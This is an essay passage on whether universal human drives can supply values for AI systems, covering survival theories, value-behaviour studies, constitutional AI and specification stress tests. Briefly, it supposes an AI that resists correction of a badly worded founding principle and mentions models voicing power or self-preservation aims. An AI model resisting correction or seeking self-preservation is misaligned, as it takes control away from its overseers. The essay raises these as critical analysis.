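If both staying alive and killing oneself count as survival, it is hard to say what the drive rules out. Suppose a man is outside a burning house with his child inside. If he runs in, the survival of his offspring has prevailed, and if he stays outside, his own has. If he runs in to save a stranger, Castiglione Ferrari can attribute this to an unusually large layer for humanity, or to the feeling of greatness that protects his opinion of himself. Since every option counts as survival, the drive gives no guidance on which to choose, and an observer learns which part of it was stronger only by watching what the man does.

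The manuscript makes one bolder claim, that people protect their group only when they and their children are safe. Volunteers who die for their country appear to refute it. But Castiglione Ferrari treats extreme devotion to a group as an abnormal enlargement of one layer, and blames wars partly on people whose survival drive is atypical. Treating exceptions as abnormalities makes this claim as hard to refute with evidence as the rest of the theory.

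Castiglione Ferrari proposes copying the layered structure of the human mind into an AI, but replacing this drive at the bottom with a different principle. That principle could be care for humanity or the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people. The designer would therefore take the architecture from the supposed universal but have to find the values elsewhere.

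An AI built this way would supposedly never remove its founding principle, just as people would not agree to remove their wish to survive, because the change would feel like the death of who they are. If so, the AI would keep a bad principle as firmly as a good one. Castiglione Ferrari considers the case of a malicious programmer. The same problem would arise if an honest programmer worded the principle slightly wrong, because the AI would resist the correction.

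### Choosing among universal drives

Some drives that people share are not worth giving to an AI. Rage is one of the seven mammalian systems. Brown's list includes rape and nepotism, many societies make revenge a duty, and Castiglione Ferrari derives fear of foreigners from the same layers as love of family. If being universal or nearly universal were enough reason to build a drive into an AI, it would justify building in these too. A designer who accepts care and rejects rage must be using some further standard, and needs to defend it.

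Part of the difficulty goes away if the AI only has to understand the drives. An assistant needs rage in its model of people, because one that didn't know people get angry would give poor advice about how to tell a brother that he is getting less of the inheritance. Sarma and Hay seem to want this kind of understanding when they cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's principle that a machine should have no purpose of its own. But they also describe desirable behaviour as "mammalian values merged with AI cognition", and they don't say which of the seven systems to leave out. Even an assistant with no drives has to decide whether to help a furious user write a letter that will ruin his brother, and it can't decide that from a model of his rage alone.

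Hou and Green's further standard is what humanity needs to exist. This may not exclude aggression. A people that never fought back might not have lasted long, and Hou and Green's example of soldiers who die for others suggests that some fighting meets the standard.

Supporters of the evolutionary proposal can favour the compromises that let people live together over what each person wants for himself. Critics reply that these compromises evolved within small groups, that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development, and that an AI which took its values from evolution would lean towards tribalism. Supporters answer that in a world of global trade and nuclear weapons, the sensible course is to treat the whole species as the tribe. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about consequences rather than an intuition that evolved in small groups, and technologically advanced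 peoples still go to war.

An AI designer has more freedom than evolution had. The philosophical paper *The Selfish Machine* argues that, because people can plan which AI systems to keep, even ruthless competition between companies may not favour selfish systems. It warns of grave danger if AI systems ever reproduce and compete without human supervision. A dog breeder similarly decides which puppies to breed from, but she has to know whether she wants a guard dog or a pet, and she can't learn that from the traits all dogs share.

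Once the designer has a standard, she can also apply it to values that are not universal. If she favours care because it reduces suffering, she might favour concern for strangers abroad for the same reason, even if most societies in history had little of it. She can still use a value's universality to judge how easily people will accept it, which matters to a company with customers everywhere, but universality no longer explains why the value is good.

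### An anthropologist's criticism

Designers might choose the right drives and still misunderstand them. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues that work on AI values relies on "thin" descriptions, which record what people do but not what it means to them. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished thin from thick descriptions, pointing out that the same eyelid movement can be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink. A thin description of a drive names only a general goal, while a thick one adds what counts as reaching it, for whom, and what may be sacrificed to reach it.

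Gifts show how much can depend on the thick part of a description. Returning favours is probably a universal, and an AI that manages someone's affairs might try to help by returning them at once. Following the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss, Schmer-Galunder observes that the delay is part of the gift. Someone who receives a basket of fruit from a neighbour and sends back goods of equal value the same afternoon has in effect paid for the fruit, and may have insulted the neighbour. An AI that did this would satisfy the thin description but damage the friendship that the exchange was meant to support.

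Places and people can also be hard to replace. If a family's identity is tied to a particular valley through obligations and ancestors buried there, an equally fertile valley elsewhere does not replace it. A utility function that gave both valleys the same number would treat them as interchangeable. Designers could give the ancestral valley a higher number, but that would still imply that enough fertile land elsewhere could make up for losing it, which the family may deny.

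Schmer-Galunder also objects to treating values as targets. In eighteenth-century Germany, foresters cleared the undergrowth and planted trees in regular rows to maximise timber. Yields rose at first, but then the soil deteriorated, storms and disease did more damage, and the full harm became visible only after generations. An AI that maximised some measure of care or survival might likewise destroy things the measure leaves out.

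The forest example is a good warning about narrow measures. Schmer-Galunder goes further and claims that optimisation assumes more is always better, whereas courage, for example, is a fitting response to danger and not the greatest possible risk. But optimisation doesn't have to assume this, because a function can give its highest score to a moderate amount, such as the temperature set on a thermostat. The objection still holds in part, because someone has to specify the right amount of courage for a firefighter, a child and a gambler, and the universal "people admire bravery" doesn't include those amounts.

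Some of the criticism fits the four proposals less well. Schmer-Galunder mentions software that reads six supposedly universal emotions from faces, despite evidence that the categories are Western. Panksepp and Biven's systems rest on comparisons of mammalian brains and behaviour, so that evidence doesn't refute them, though their English labels may still mislead. Schmer-Galunder also makes universal claims, such as that people everywhere become persons through their relations with others. This claim is about as abstract as Hou and Green's "society", and is open to the same complaint Geertz made about empty categories.

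Schmer-Galunder's practical advice is to let affected communities interpret their own values, to protect what resists optimisation, and to hold designers accountable across generations. An anthropologist has to live in a culture for one to three years to learn it thoroughly, which Schmer-Galunder concedes is impractical as a method for AI. The paper also acknowledges that anthropology spent much of its early history classifying colonised peoples in terms they had not chosen.

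### Reflection, correction and limits

One answer proponents give to these problems is that reflection is itself a human trait. People evolved to like sugar and fat when both were scarce, and many now wish they wanted them less. Societies allow small mistakes, put warning labels on larger ones, and step in when the stakes are high. An AI could do the same and give more weight to what people would want on reflection. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed making this the AI's entire target. He called it *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Supporters of the evolutionary proposal rely on reflection mainly where evolved desires have become harmful.

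This works well for sugar, because most people who overeat also want to live, but less well for revenge. One man may reflect on his brother's murder and decide to forgive, while another decides that he has been a coward. If both have the facts right, the AI needs a reason to prefer one conclusion, or a rule for what to do when people's reflections don't agree. Some supporters would limit how far the reflection can move from what people now want, but someone has to set that limit.

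A second answer is that the AI can start with a rough idea of human values and correct it. Sarma and Hay's program stays uncertain about those values and keeps revising its estimate. This protects people against a poor first guess only if the mistakes show up in what the program observes. A user who follows bad advice out of politeness, or because he has lost the habit of deciding for himself, looks satisfied. More observation won't solve the selection problem either. A program that watches enough people will learn that they take revenge and get better at predicting when, but it won't learn whether to help them do it.

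The most modest approach is to use universals only as limits on what an AI may do. Nearly everybody agrees, for example, that it should not kill all humans. Supporters of the evolutionary proposal add that an AI should be very reluctant to make choices that people can't later undo, so that mistakes can be corrected. Hou and Green's values can also serve as limits, because Hou and Green allow each value to be stated negatively, such as "avoid extinction" instead of "seek survival".

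The negative version is safer because people can satisfy it in countless ways. An AI trying to make human survival as certain as possible could always do more, and might restrict travel to prevent epidemics or press people to have more children. An AI that only has to avoid causing extinction has no such reason to interfere. The negative version also answers much of Schmer-Galunder's objection to targets, since a limit gives an AI nothing to maximise.

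A limit of this kind provides very little guidance when guidance is measured in bits. If it excludes one course of action in a thousand, it provides log₂(1,000 ÷ 999), or about 0.0014 bits. But this measure doesn't account for how bad the excluded option is, and that option may be the one that kills everyone. The limit could therefore be the most important rule an AI has and still not help the woman decide whether to move back to her father's village.

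Limits also need interpretation. Most plans that could harm humanity carry only a small chance of disaster, so a ban on any risk of extinction might forbid much useful research in biology, while a ban only on plans certain to cause extinction would forbid almost nothing. Designers have to choose a probability threshold between these extremes. People who all want humanity to survive may choose very different thresholds, depending on how much they hope to gain from the research and how far they trust the people doing it.

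## Tests of how far an abstract principle settles what to do

Psychologists have studied how far a shared aim determines a decision by asking people what they count as an example of a value and checking whether people's values predict what they do. Computer scientists have studied the same question in language models by comparing how different models act when written principles conflict.

These studies are about values and principles, so they test drives only indirectly. Somebody has to read a principle and apply it, whereas hunger moves people who have never heard a principle about food. But once we put a drive into words and ask a person or a program to act on them, the words can leave as much undecided as any other principle. The results therefore matter most for an AI whose designers write down the drives it should serve.

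### What people name as examples of a value

In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked 630 people in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales, mostly students, for examples of 23 values from Schwartz's list, such as freedom, wealth and family security. For each of four values, participants described situations in which it was important, who was there and what they did. Earlier surveys had found that country explains only 2 to 12 per cent of the variation in how important people consider a value. The researchers expected the examples to differ more between countries, because people's surroundings differ.

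Participants disagreed so much with their own compatriots that differences between countries were hard to detect. Only seven examples in Brazil and seven in Britain came from at least half of the people who answered about the value in question. In India there were none, although many Indian participants were writing in a second language and the researchers struggled to interpret some of their answers.

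One of the seven Brazilian examples was supporting one's parents, which 16 of 30 people mentioned under family security, while some Brazilians thought of electric fences. Two differences between countries were large. Under protecting the environment, 62 per cent of Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3 per cent of Indians. Under creativity, 57 per cent of British participants mentioned art, compared with 6 per cent of Indians. Some other examples reflected local institutions, such as caste, which Indian participants brought up under equality.

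People may also leave out what they take for granted. Indian participants hardly mentioned saving water as a way to protect the environment, although it is part of daily life where they live. Hanel and colleagues therefore ran a second study to test whether people recognise examples they wouldn't think of themselves. They gave 677 people in Brazil and Britain short descriptions of acts and asked which of six values each act promoted most. Brazilians clearly favoured the value the act was meant to illustrate for 94 of 138 acts, and British participants for 110 of 137. British participants had seldom thought of saving water, but they easily matched it to the environment.

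There were a few striking exceptions. For "living your own life and not following the crowd", 83 per cent of British participants chose freedom, while 84 per cent of Brazilians chose self-discipline.

Hanel and colleagues conclude that people in the two countries share the abstract meaning of most values. That seems right, but recognising an example of a value is easier than choosing what to do. Participants were shown an act and matched it to one of six value labels, five of them picked at random, whereas someone who wants advice starts with a value and has to choose an act. A participant who matched every act correctly would know that recycling, saving water, walking short distances and insulating the house all protect the environment, but would still not know which to do first.

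People can share a value and draw different conclusions from it. Hanel and colleagues cite earlier research in which Turkish people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less. In most European countries, people who valued equality more also supported gender equality more, but in Turkey the relation was slightly negative.

### Do values predict what people do?

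In *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) looked at earlier studies that related general moral values to particular kinds of behaviour. The correlations, where there were any, were no higher than 0.2 to 0.3. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it explains, so at best these values explained about 4 to 9 per cent of the differences in behaviour. The true figure may be lower, because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no correlation.

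The researchers then ran three studies of their own in the Netherlands. In the first, 2,320 adults reported how much care and fairness mattered in their moral judgements, and how many hours a week they spent looking after someone without pay. Their moral ratings were almost unrelated to those hours, with a standardised coefficient of 0.03, where 0 means no relation. In the second, 1,396 people answered questions about four of the seven cooperative morals that Curry and colleagues had proposed, and reported how closely they had followed the rules during the first COVID-19 lockdown. The four morals explained at most 2.7 per cent of the variation in rule-following beyond what age, sex and education explained.

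These tests probably understate somewhat how closely values are related to behaviour. Three quarters of the people in the first study gave no informal care, many of them presumably because nobody close to them needed it. A devoted son with healthy parents would score zero. In the second study, people's answers to the questions about each moral were not very consistent with one another, and unreliable measures make correlations look smaller than they are.

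Still, there are good reasons to expect only a weak relation between values and behaviour. According to Van den Berg and colleagues, a value affects behaviour only if the person notices that it is at stake, judges what it requires, intends to do it, and then does it. If each of these four steps goes as the value suggests in 70 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all four do so in only 24 per cent (0.7⁴). Even then, two people with the same value may act differently. One man drives his mother to hospital well above the speed limit because he cares about her, while another keeps to the limit because he cares about the people he might hit.

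The second step depends on what a person thinks the value covers. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, argue that a value can guide an act only if the person sees the act as a valid example of it. If a woman has never thought of a phone call as help, valuing helpfulness will not lead her to phone her uncle more often.

More specific values predicted behavior somewhat better. In their third study, van den Berg and colleagues asked 2,379 people how often they ate meat substitutes. The coefficient was 0.07 for the general value of care and fairness and 0.23 for concern for animals. With both in the same model, the coefficient for the general value dropped to 0.02 and was no longer significant. Even concern for animals had very little to do with how often people ate chicken.

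Values also predict habits better than they predict single acts. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* reports that values correlated weakly with most individual everyday acts. When the researchers combined the acts related to each value, the average correlation was 0.37, which corresponds to about 14 per cent of the variation. Lake, Sneddon and colleagues, in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, followed Australian adults and found that values highly important to a person correlated more strongly with behaviour one and two years later than less important values did.

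The values that people rank highest do not always predict behaviour best. Bardi and Schwartz (2003) report in *Values and Behavior* that tradition and stimulation relate strongly to the behaviour that expresses them, but benevolence does so only marginally, although people in nearly every country rank it near the top. This may be because friends expect help, so most people give it whether or not they consider benevolence especially important. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, 11 of 19 values correlated most strongly with the behaviour they were supposed to motivate. The caring form of benevolence was one of the exceptions, correlating more strongly with behaviour linked to a neighbouring value.

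Researchers can still use such correlations to explain behaviour. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors* proposes examining which values are associated with a kind of behaviour to learn what motivates it, and applies this approach in a meta-analysis of helpful and harmful acts. This is a reasonable way to learn why people volunteer, but it doesn't settle whether someone should volunteer on a given day.

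None of these correlations shows that a universal drive is weak, because a correlation depends on differences between people. Suppose every adult cared equally about their parents. This concern might be the only reason any old person gets fed, yet it would not correlate with hours spent helping parents, because people who gave many hours would feel no more of it than people who gave few. Something other than the shared drive would have to explain why one daughter moves home and another sends money.

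### One sentence about humanity

Developers often train language models with written principles. In constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using such principles and judges which of two answers fits them better. Training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

In 2023, Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list of principles aimed at particular faults, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. For the largest models they tried, it largely could. These models gave harmless answers and expressed no interest in power, without having been given a rule about it. More detailed principles gave the researchers finer control over particular kinds of harm. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because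 today's models are far more capable, but it remains a clear example of a very general principle that appeared to work.

The choice of behaviour probably helped, because almost any idea of humanity's good counts against a chatbot that wants power. People who share the principle still disagree on other questions. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of a factory that pollutes a region. One person defends it because it brings jobs and prosperity to the community, and another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. Both argue from the same value, so "do what's best for the region" would not settle their disagreement.

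Companies therefore combine broad values with specific guidance, in different proportions. OpenAI's April 2025 model specification contains general principles such as "assume best intentions", along with narrower rules and worked examples. In one example, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies more on explaining values and trusting the model's judgement, and reserves absolute prohibitions for a few very serious harms.

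Another option is to let the user supply the detail. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing, a broad aim that includes health, meaning, character and close relationships. They accept that the ingredients of a good life vary between cultures and stages of life, so they want users to choose what the system helps them pursue. Some users might want it only to follow instructions, while others might ask it to hold them to their long-term goals. This avoids imposing one idea of the good life on everybody, but it works less well for someone who asks for advice because she doesn't know which of her goals should come first.

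### How much do principles leave to whoever applies them?

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he feels tired and can't concentrate. An accurate answer might mention depression, diabetes and brain tumours. A calming answer would tell him to rest, and a cautious one would send him to a doctor. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use a case like this to show that someone who compares such answers has to decide which principle matters most. They call the freedom to make this choice *alignment discretion* and compare it to a judge's discretion.

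To measure it, they took two collections of paired answers, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, in which people had already marked the better answer of each pair. They added 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had OpenAI's model GPT-4o decide, for each principle separately, which answer fitted it better or whether it favoured neither. There are three possible results:

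- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. With two answers to choose from, this gives 1 bit of guidance.
- *Conflict*: some principles favour one answer and some the other.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either answer, so together they give 0 bits.

The principles conflicted in only 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. The rest include pairs to which no principle applied, so a low rate of conflict doesn't mean that the principles usually settled the matter. Buyl and colleagues point out that developers can reduce conflict by making principles more specific, but that more pairs may then fall under no principle, which is again the trade-off between coverage and guidance.

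When principles conflicted over a pair, the researchers could see which ones a person or model tended to side with and rank them, as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. They also counted how often people and models went against a consensus.

| Who compared the answers | Went against a consensus (Anthropic / Peking data) | Principles in a different order from people's (Anthropic / Peking data) |
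|---|---|---|
| People | 29% / 14% | – |
| GPT-4o | 1% / 1% | 35% / 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% / 7% | 37% / 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% / 8% | 53% / 16% |

The last column gives the share of pairs of principles that the model ranked in the opposite order from people. Two random rankings would differ on about half the pairs, so DeepSeek-V3 was no closer to the human ranking than chance on the Anthropic data. It was much closer on the Peking data, where the people themselves seem to have put more weight on helpfulness.

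Buyl and colleagues call going against a consensus arbitrary, which is too harsh on the people who did it. GPT-4o almost never went against a consensus because its own judgements defined the consensus. When a person disagreed, the person may have been careless, or GPT-4o may have been wrong about which answer was crueller. The researchers acknowledge that applying even a single principle such as "reject cruelty" takes some judgement. Separating the two explanations would require several people to apply each principle to the same pairs.

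### A stress test of a specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, deliberately looked for conflicts. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests for which no answer could fully serve both values in a pair. In one request, an employee who faces the board in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve costs. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user strongly favoured one of the values.

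The researchers put the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. For example, scores of 6, 6, 3, 1 and 1 from five models on the same value have a standard deviation of about 2.2, above the threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement. Of about 300,000 varied requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced it among most of the models.

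These rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversations, because the researchers deliberately chose hard requests. The twelve models also came from companies with different specifications, so their disagreements don't show how much any one specification leaves open. A better test compares five OpenAI models that all had the same specification. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with it.

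| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five answers complied | No answer clearly complied |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The second row shows two problems. In about 5 per cent of these requests, five models gave quite different answers and none was clearly acceptable, which suggests that the specification asked for incompatible things. For instance, a model that refuses a risky request from someone who may be a researcher fails to assume best intentions, but if it helps, it may break a safety rule. In about 18 per cent, the models gave very different answers that all complied with the specification, so it did not determine which to give. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe while others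 only refused, and the judges passed all of these responses.

The judges did not agree very well either. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68 to 77 per cent of answers, and kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.42. In one case, a parent with religious objections wanted a home science course that would prepare the children for college but leave out evolution and climate change. Two judges had read the same wording about accuracy but disagreed about the resulting course. One accepted it because nothing in it was false, while the other rejected it because leaving out well-established theories was itself inaccurate.

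Zhang and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle many of these requests better. Where a document contradicts itself, though, a more capable model can only get better at guessing what the writers would have wanted.

### Where does the guidance come from?

An experienced nurse who is told to "look after bed four" can do an excellent job, but mostly because her training taught her what looking after a patient involves. Any experiment in which a capable language model acts sensibly on a principle that specifies little has a similar problem. The model has learned from an enormous amount of text how people usually behave, and that knowledge may guide its actions far more than the principle does.

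Kundu and colleagues' result fits this explanation. "Do what's best for humanity" is the same sentence for every model, so if larger models can do more with it, the difference has to come from what they have learned. The experiment therefore can't show that the sentence contained enough guidance on its own.

This matters for universal drives because the text a model learns from has a cultural slant. Much of the text on the internet is in English, and people in rich countries have written a disproportionate amount of it. A designer could give a model a principle that is true everywhere, such as "people want their relatives to do well", and still get advice that follows the habits of the people who write most about their relatives online.

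Buyl and colleagues' rankings give some indirect evidence. Nobody had told the models how to rank the 21 principles, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 ranked them in fairly similar ways, with democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views mostly near the top. That order must have come from their training, which includes both the text they first learned from and later training to behave in particular ways. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude models tended to show more ethical responsibility, Gemini more emotional depth and OpenAI's models more efficiency. Since these companies draw on much of the same public text, the later training probably explains part of the difference.

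A researcher could separate the principle from the training by asking the same question with and without the principle. Take a dilemma about an old parent with four possible courses, A to D. Ask a model for advice 100 times with no principle, 100 times with "care for kin", and 100 times with that principle and a description of how families in a particular town look after the old. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

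| What the model receives | A | B | C | D | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No principle | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.36 bits |
| "Care for kin" | 75 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1.19 bits |
| "Care for kin" and local detail | 5 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 0.57 bits |

If the model favoured no option, the uncertainty would be 2 bits. Training alone removes 0.64 bits, adding the principle removes another 0.17, and adding the local detail removes a further 0.62. An experimenter who ran only the second condition would see the model recommend A three times in four and might conclude that care for kin favours A, although the model recommended A almost as often without the principle.

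The researcher should record the model's most common answer as well as its uncertainty, since a principle could change that answer from A to B without making the model more or less consistent. The researcher should also try a sentence that has the same solemn tone but gives no guidance, such as "act in the true spirit of the matter". If this changes the answers as much as "care for kin" does, the model is reacting to the tone.

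The test would be stricter with an invented society, which the model can't have read about. The researcher could make up an island where old people live with a godchild and take a son's offer of a room as an insult. Given only the island's name and the principle "care for kin", the model should respond with a question about how people there look after their parents. If it recommends the son's spare room straight away, it is filling the gap from its training. Once the researcher describes the custom, the model should change its advice.

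Researchers could measure the cultural slant itself by training two models on text from different countries and giving both the same principle, but this would be expensive. They could instead ask one model the same question in Portuguese and in English, without naming a country. A difference between the answers would be hard to interpret, because the language hints at where the user lives and the model might be adapting sensibly to a Brazilian user. Either way, the researchers would have to compare the advice with what people in each place consider good advice, and people in one place may not agree, as Hanel and colleagues' participants show.

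### Work abroad or an ageing parent

Ana is an engineer in João Pessoa, the Brazilian city where Hanel and colleagues recruited their students. She is an invented case. A company in Cardiff has offered her a job, and she would take her nine-year-old son with her. Her mother is 78, lives alone, forgets her tablets and has fallen twice this year. Ana's brother lives twenty minutes from their mother. Ana asks an AI what to do, and it can see eight courses:

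1. She turns down the job and moves in with her mother.
2. She turns down the job, keeps her own flat and pays a carer to come during the day.
3. She takes the job for one year while her brother looks after their mother, then returns.
4. She takes the job for good and pays for a live-in carer out of her higher salary.
5. She takes the job and brings her mother to Cardiff.
6. She takes the job and moves her mother into a care home.
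7. She takes the job and leaves her mother to cope alone.
8. She turns down the job and leaves her mother to cope alone.

The AI could start with the drives that people most often call universal.

| Drive | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 7 and 8, because another fall could kill her mother | How much risk is acceptable, and how much comfort or freedom her mother should give up to be safer |
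| Care for kin | 7 and 8 | Whether her mother, her son or her brother comes first, and whether paying for care counts as caring |
| Empathy | 7 and 8, and settling any of the others without asking her mother | Whose feelings should weigh most if they conflict |
| The search for meaning | Nothing | Whether Ana would find more meaning in the job or in looking after her mother |

Together the four drives rule out two of the eight courses, which is about 0.4 bits of guidance. Survival alone would have given as much. Almost anyone would rank courses 7 and 8 below the rest, so the drives give a partial ordering that leaves courses 1 to 6 unranked. Care for kin gives reasons both for and against the move, which might be good for Ana's son and hard on her brother.

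Ana also has these drives already. She loves her mother, or she would not be asking. An AI that reminded her of this would be telling her something she already knew.

Local facts and customs help more. Suppose her mother can't get a visa, which rules out course 5. Suppose also that everyone in her mother's street, including her mother, would take a care home to mean that her children had abandoned her. Ana could still choose course 6, but it would hurt her mother in a way it might not hurt a woman in Cardiff, so she drops it. Four courses remain, and the AI has gained another 0.6 bits of information. It had to learn from Ana how people in the street see care homes. Sixteen of the 30 Brazilians who gave examples of family security mentioned supporting their parents, so an AI that guessed Ana's view from her address would have little evidence for its guess.

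The last 2 bits come from the answers of Ana and her family. Ana tells the AI that she wants the job mainly for a qualification that takes a year, and that she would never forgive herself if she missed her mother's last good years. The doctor expects her mother to have several good years left. Her brother will take over for a year but no longer, and her mother, when Ana finally asks her, says that a year is fine if they speak every evening. These answers leave only course 3.

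How much credit the drives get depends on whether the AI considers them before or after Ana's priorities. If it had asked Ana about her priorities first, her answers would also have ruled out courses 7 and 8, and the drives would have added nothing. The drives are most useful when the AI can't ask, for example when it has to decide whether to call an ambulance for a stranger.

In Ana's case, the model's most useful response is probably four questions: what her mother wants, what her brother will agree to, what she hopes to get from the job, and whether she could go later. An immediate recommendation would have to rest on assumed answers, most likely based on what families in the model's training text tend to do. If her brother had refused, Ana's drives would have been the same, but she would have had to choose among courses 1, 2 and 4.
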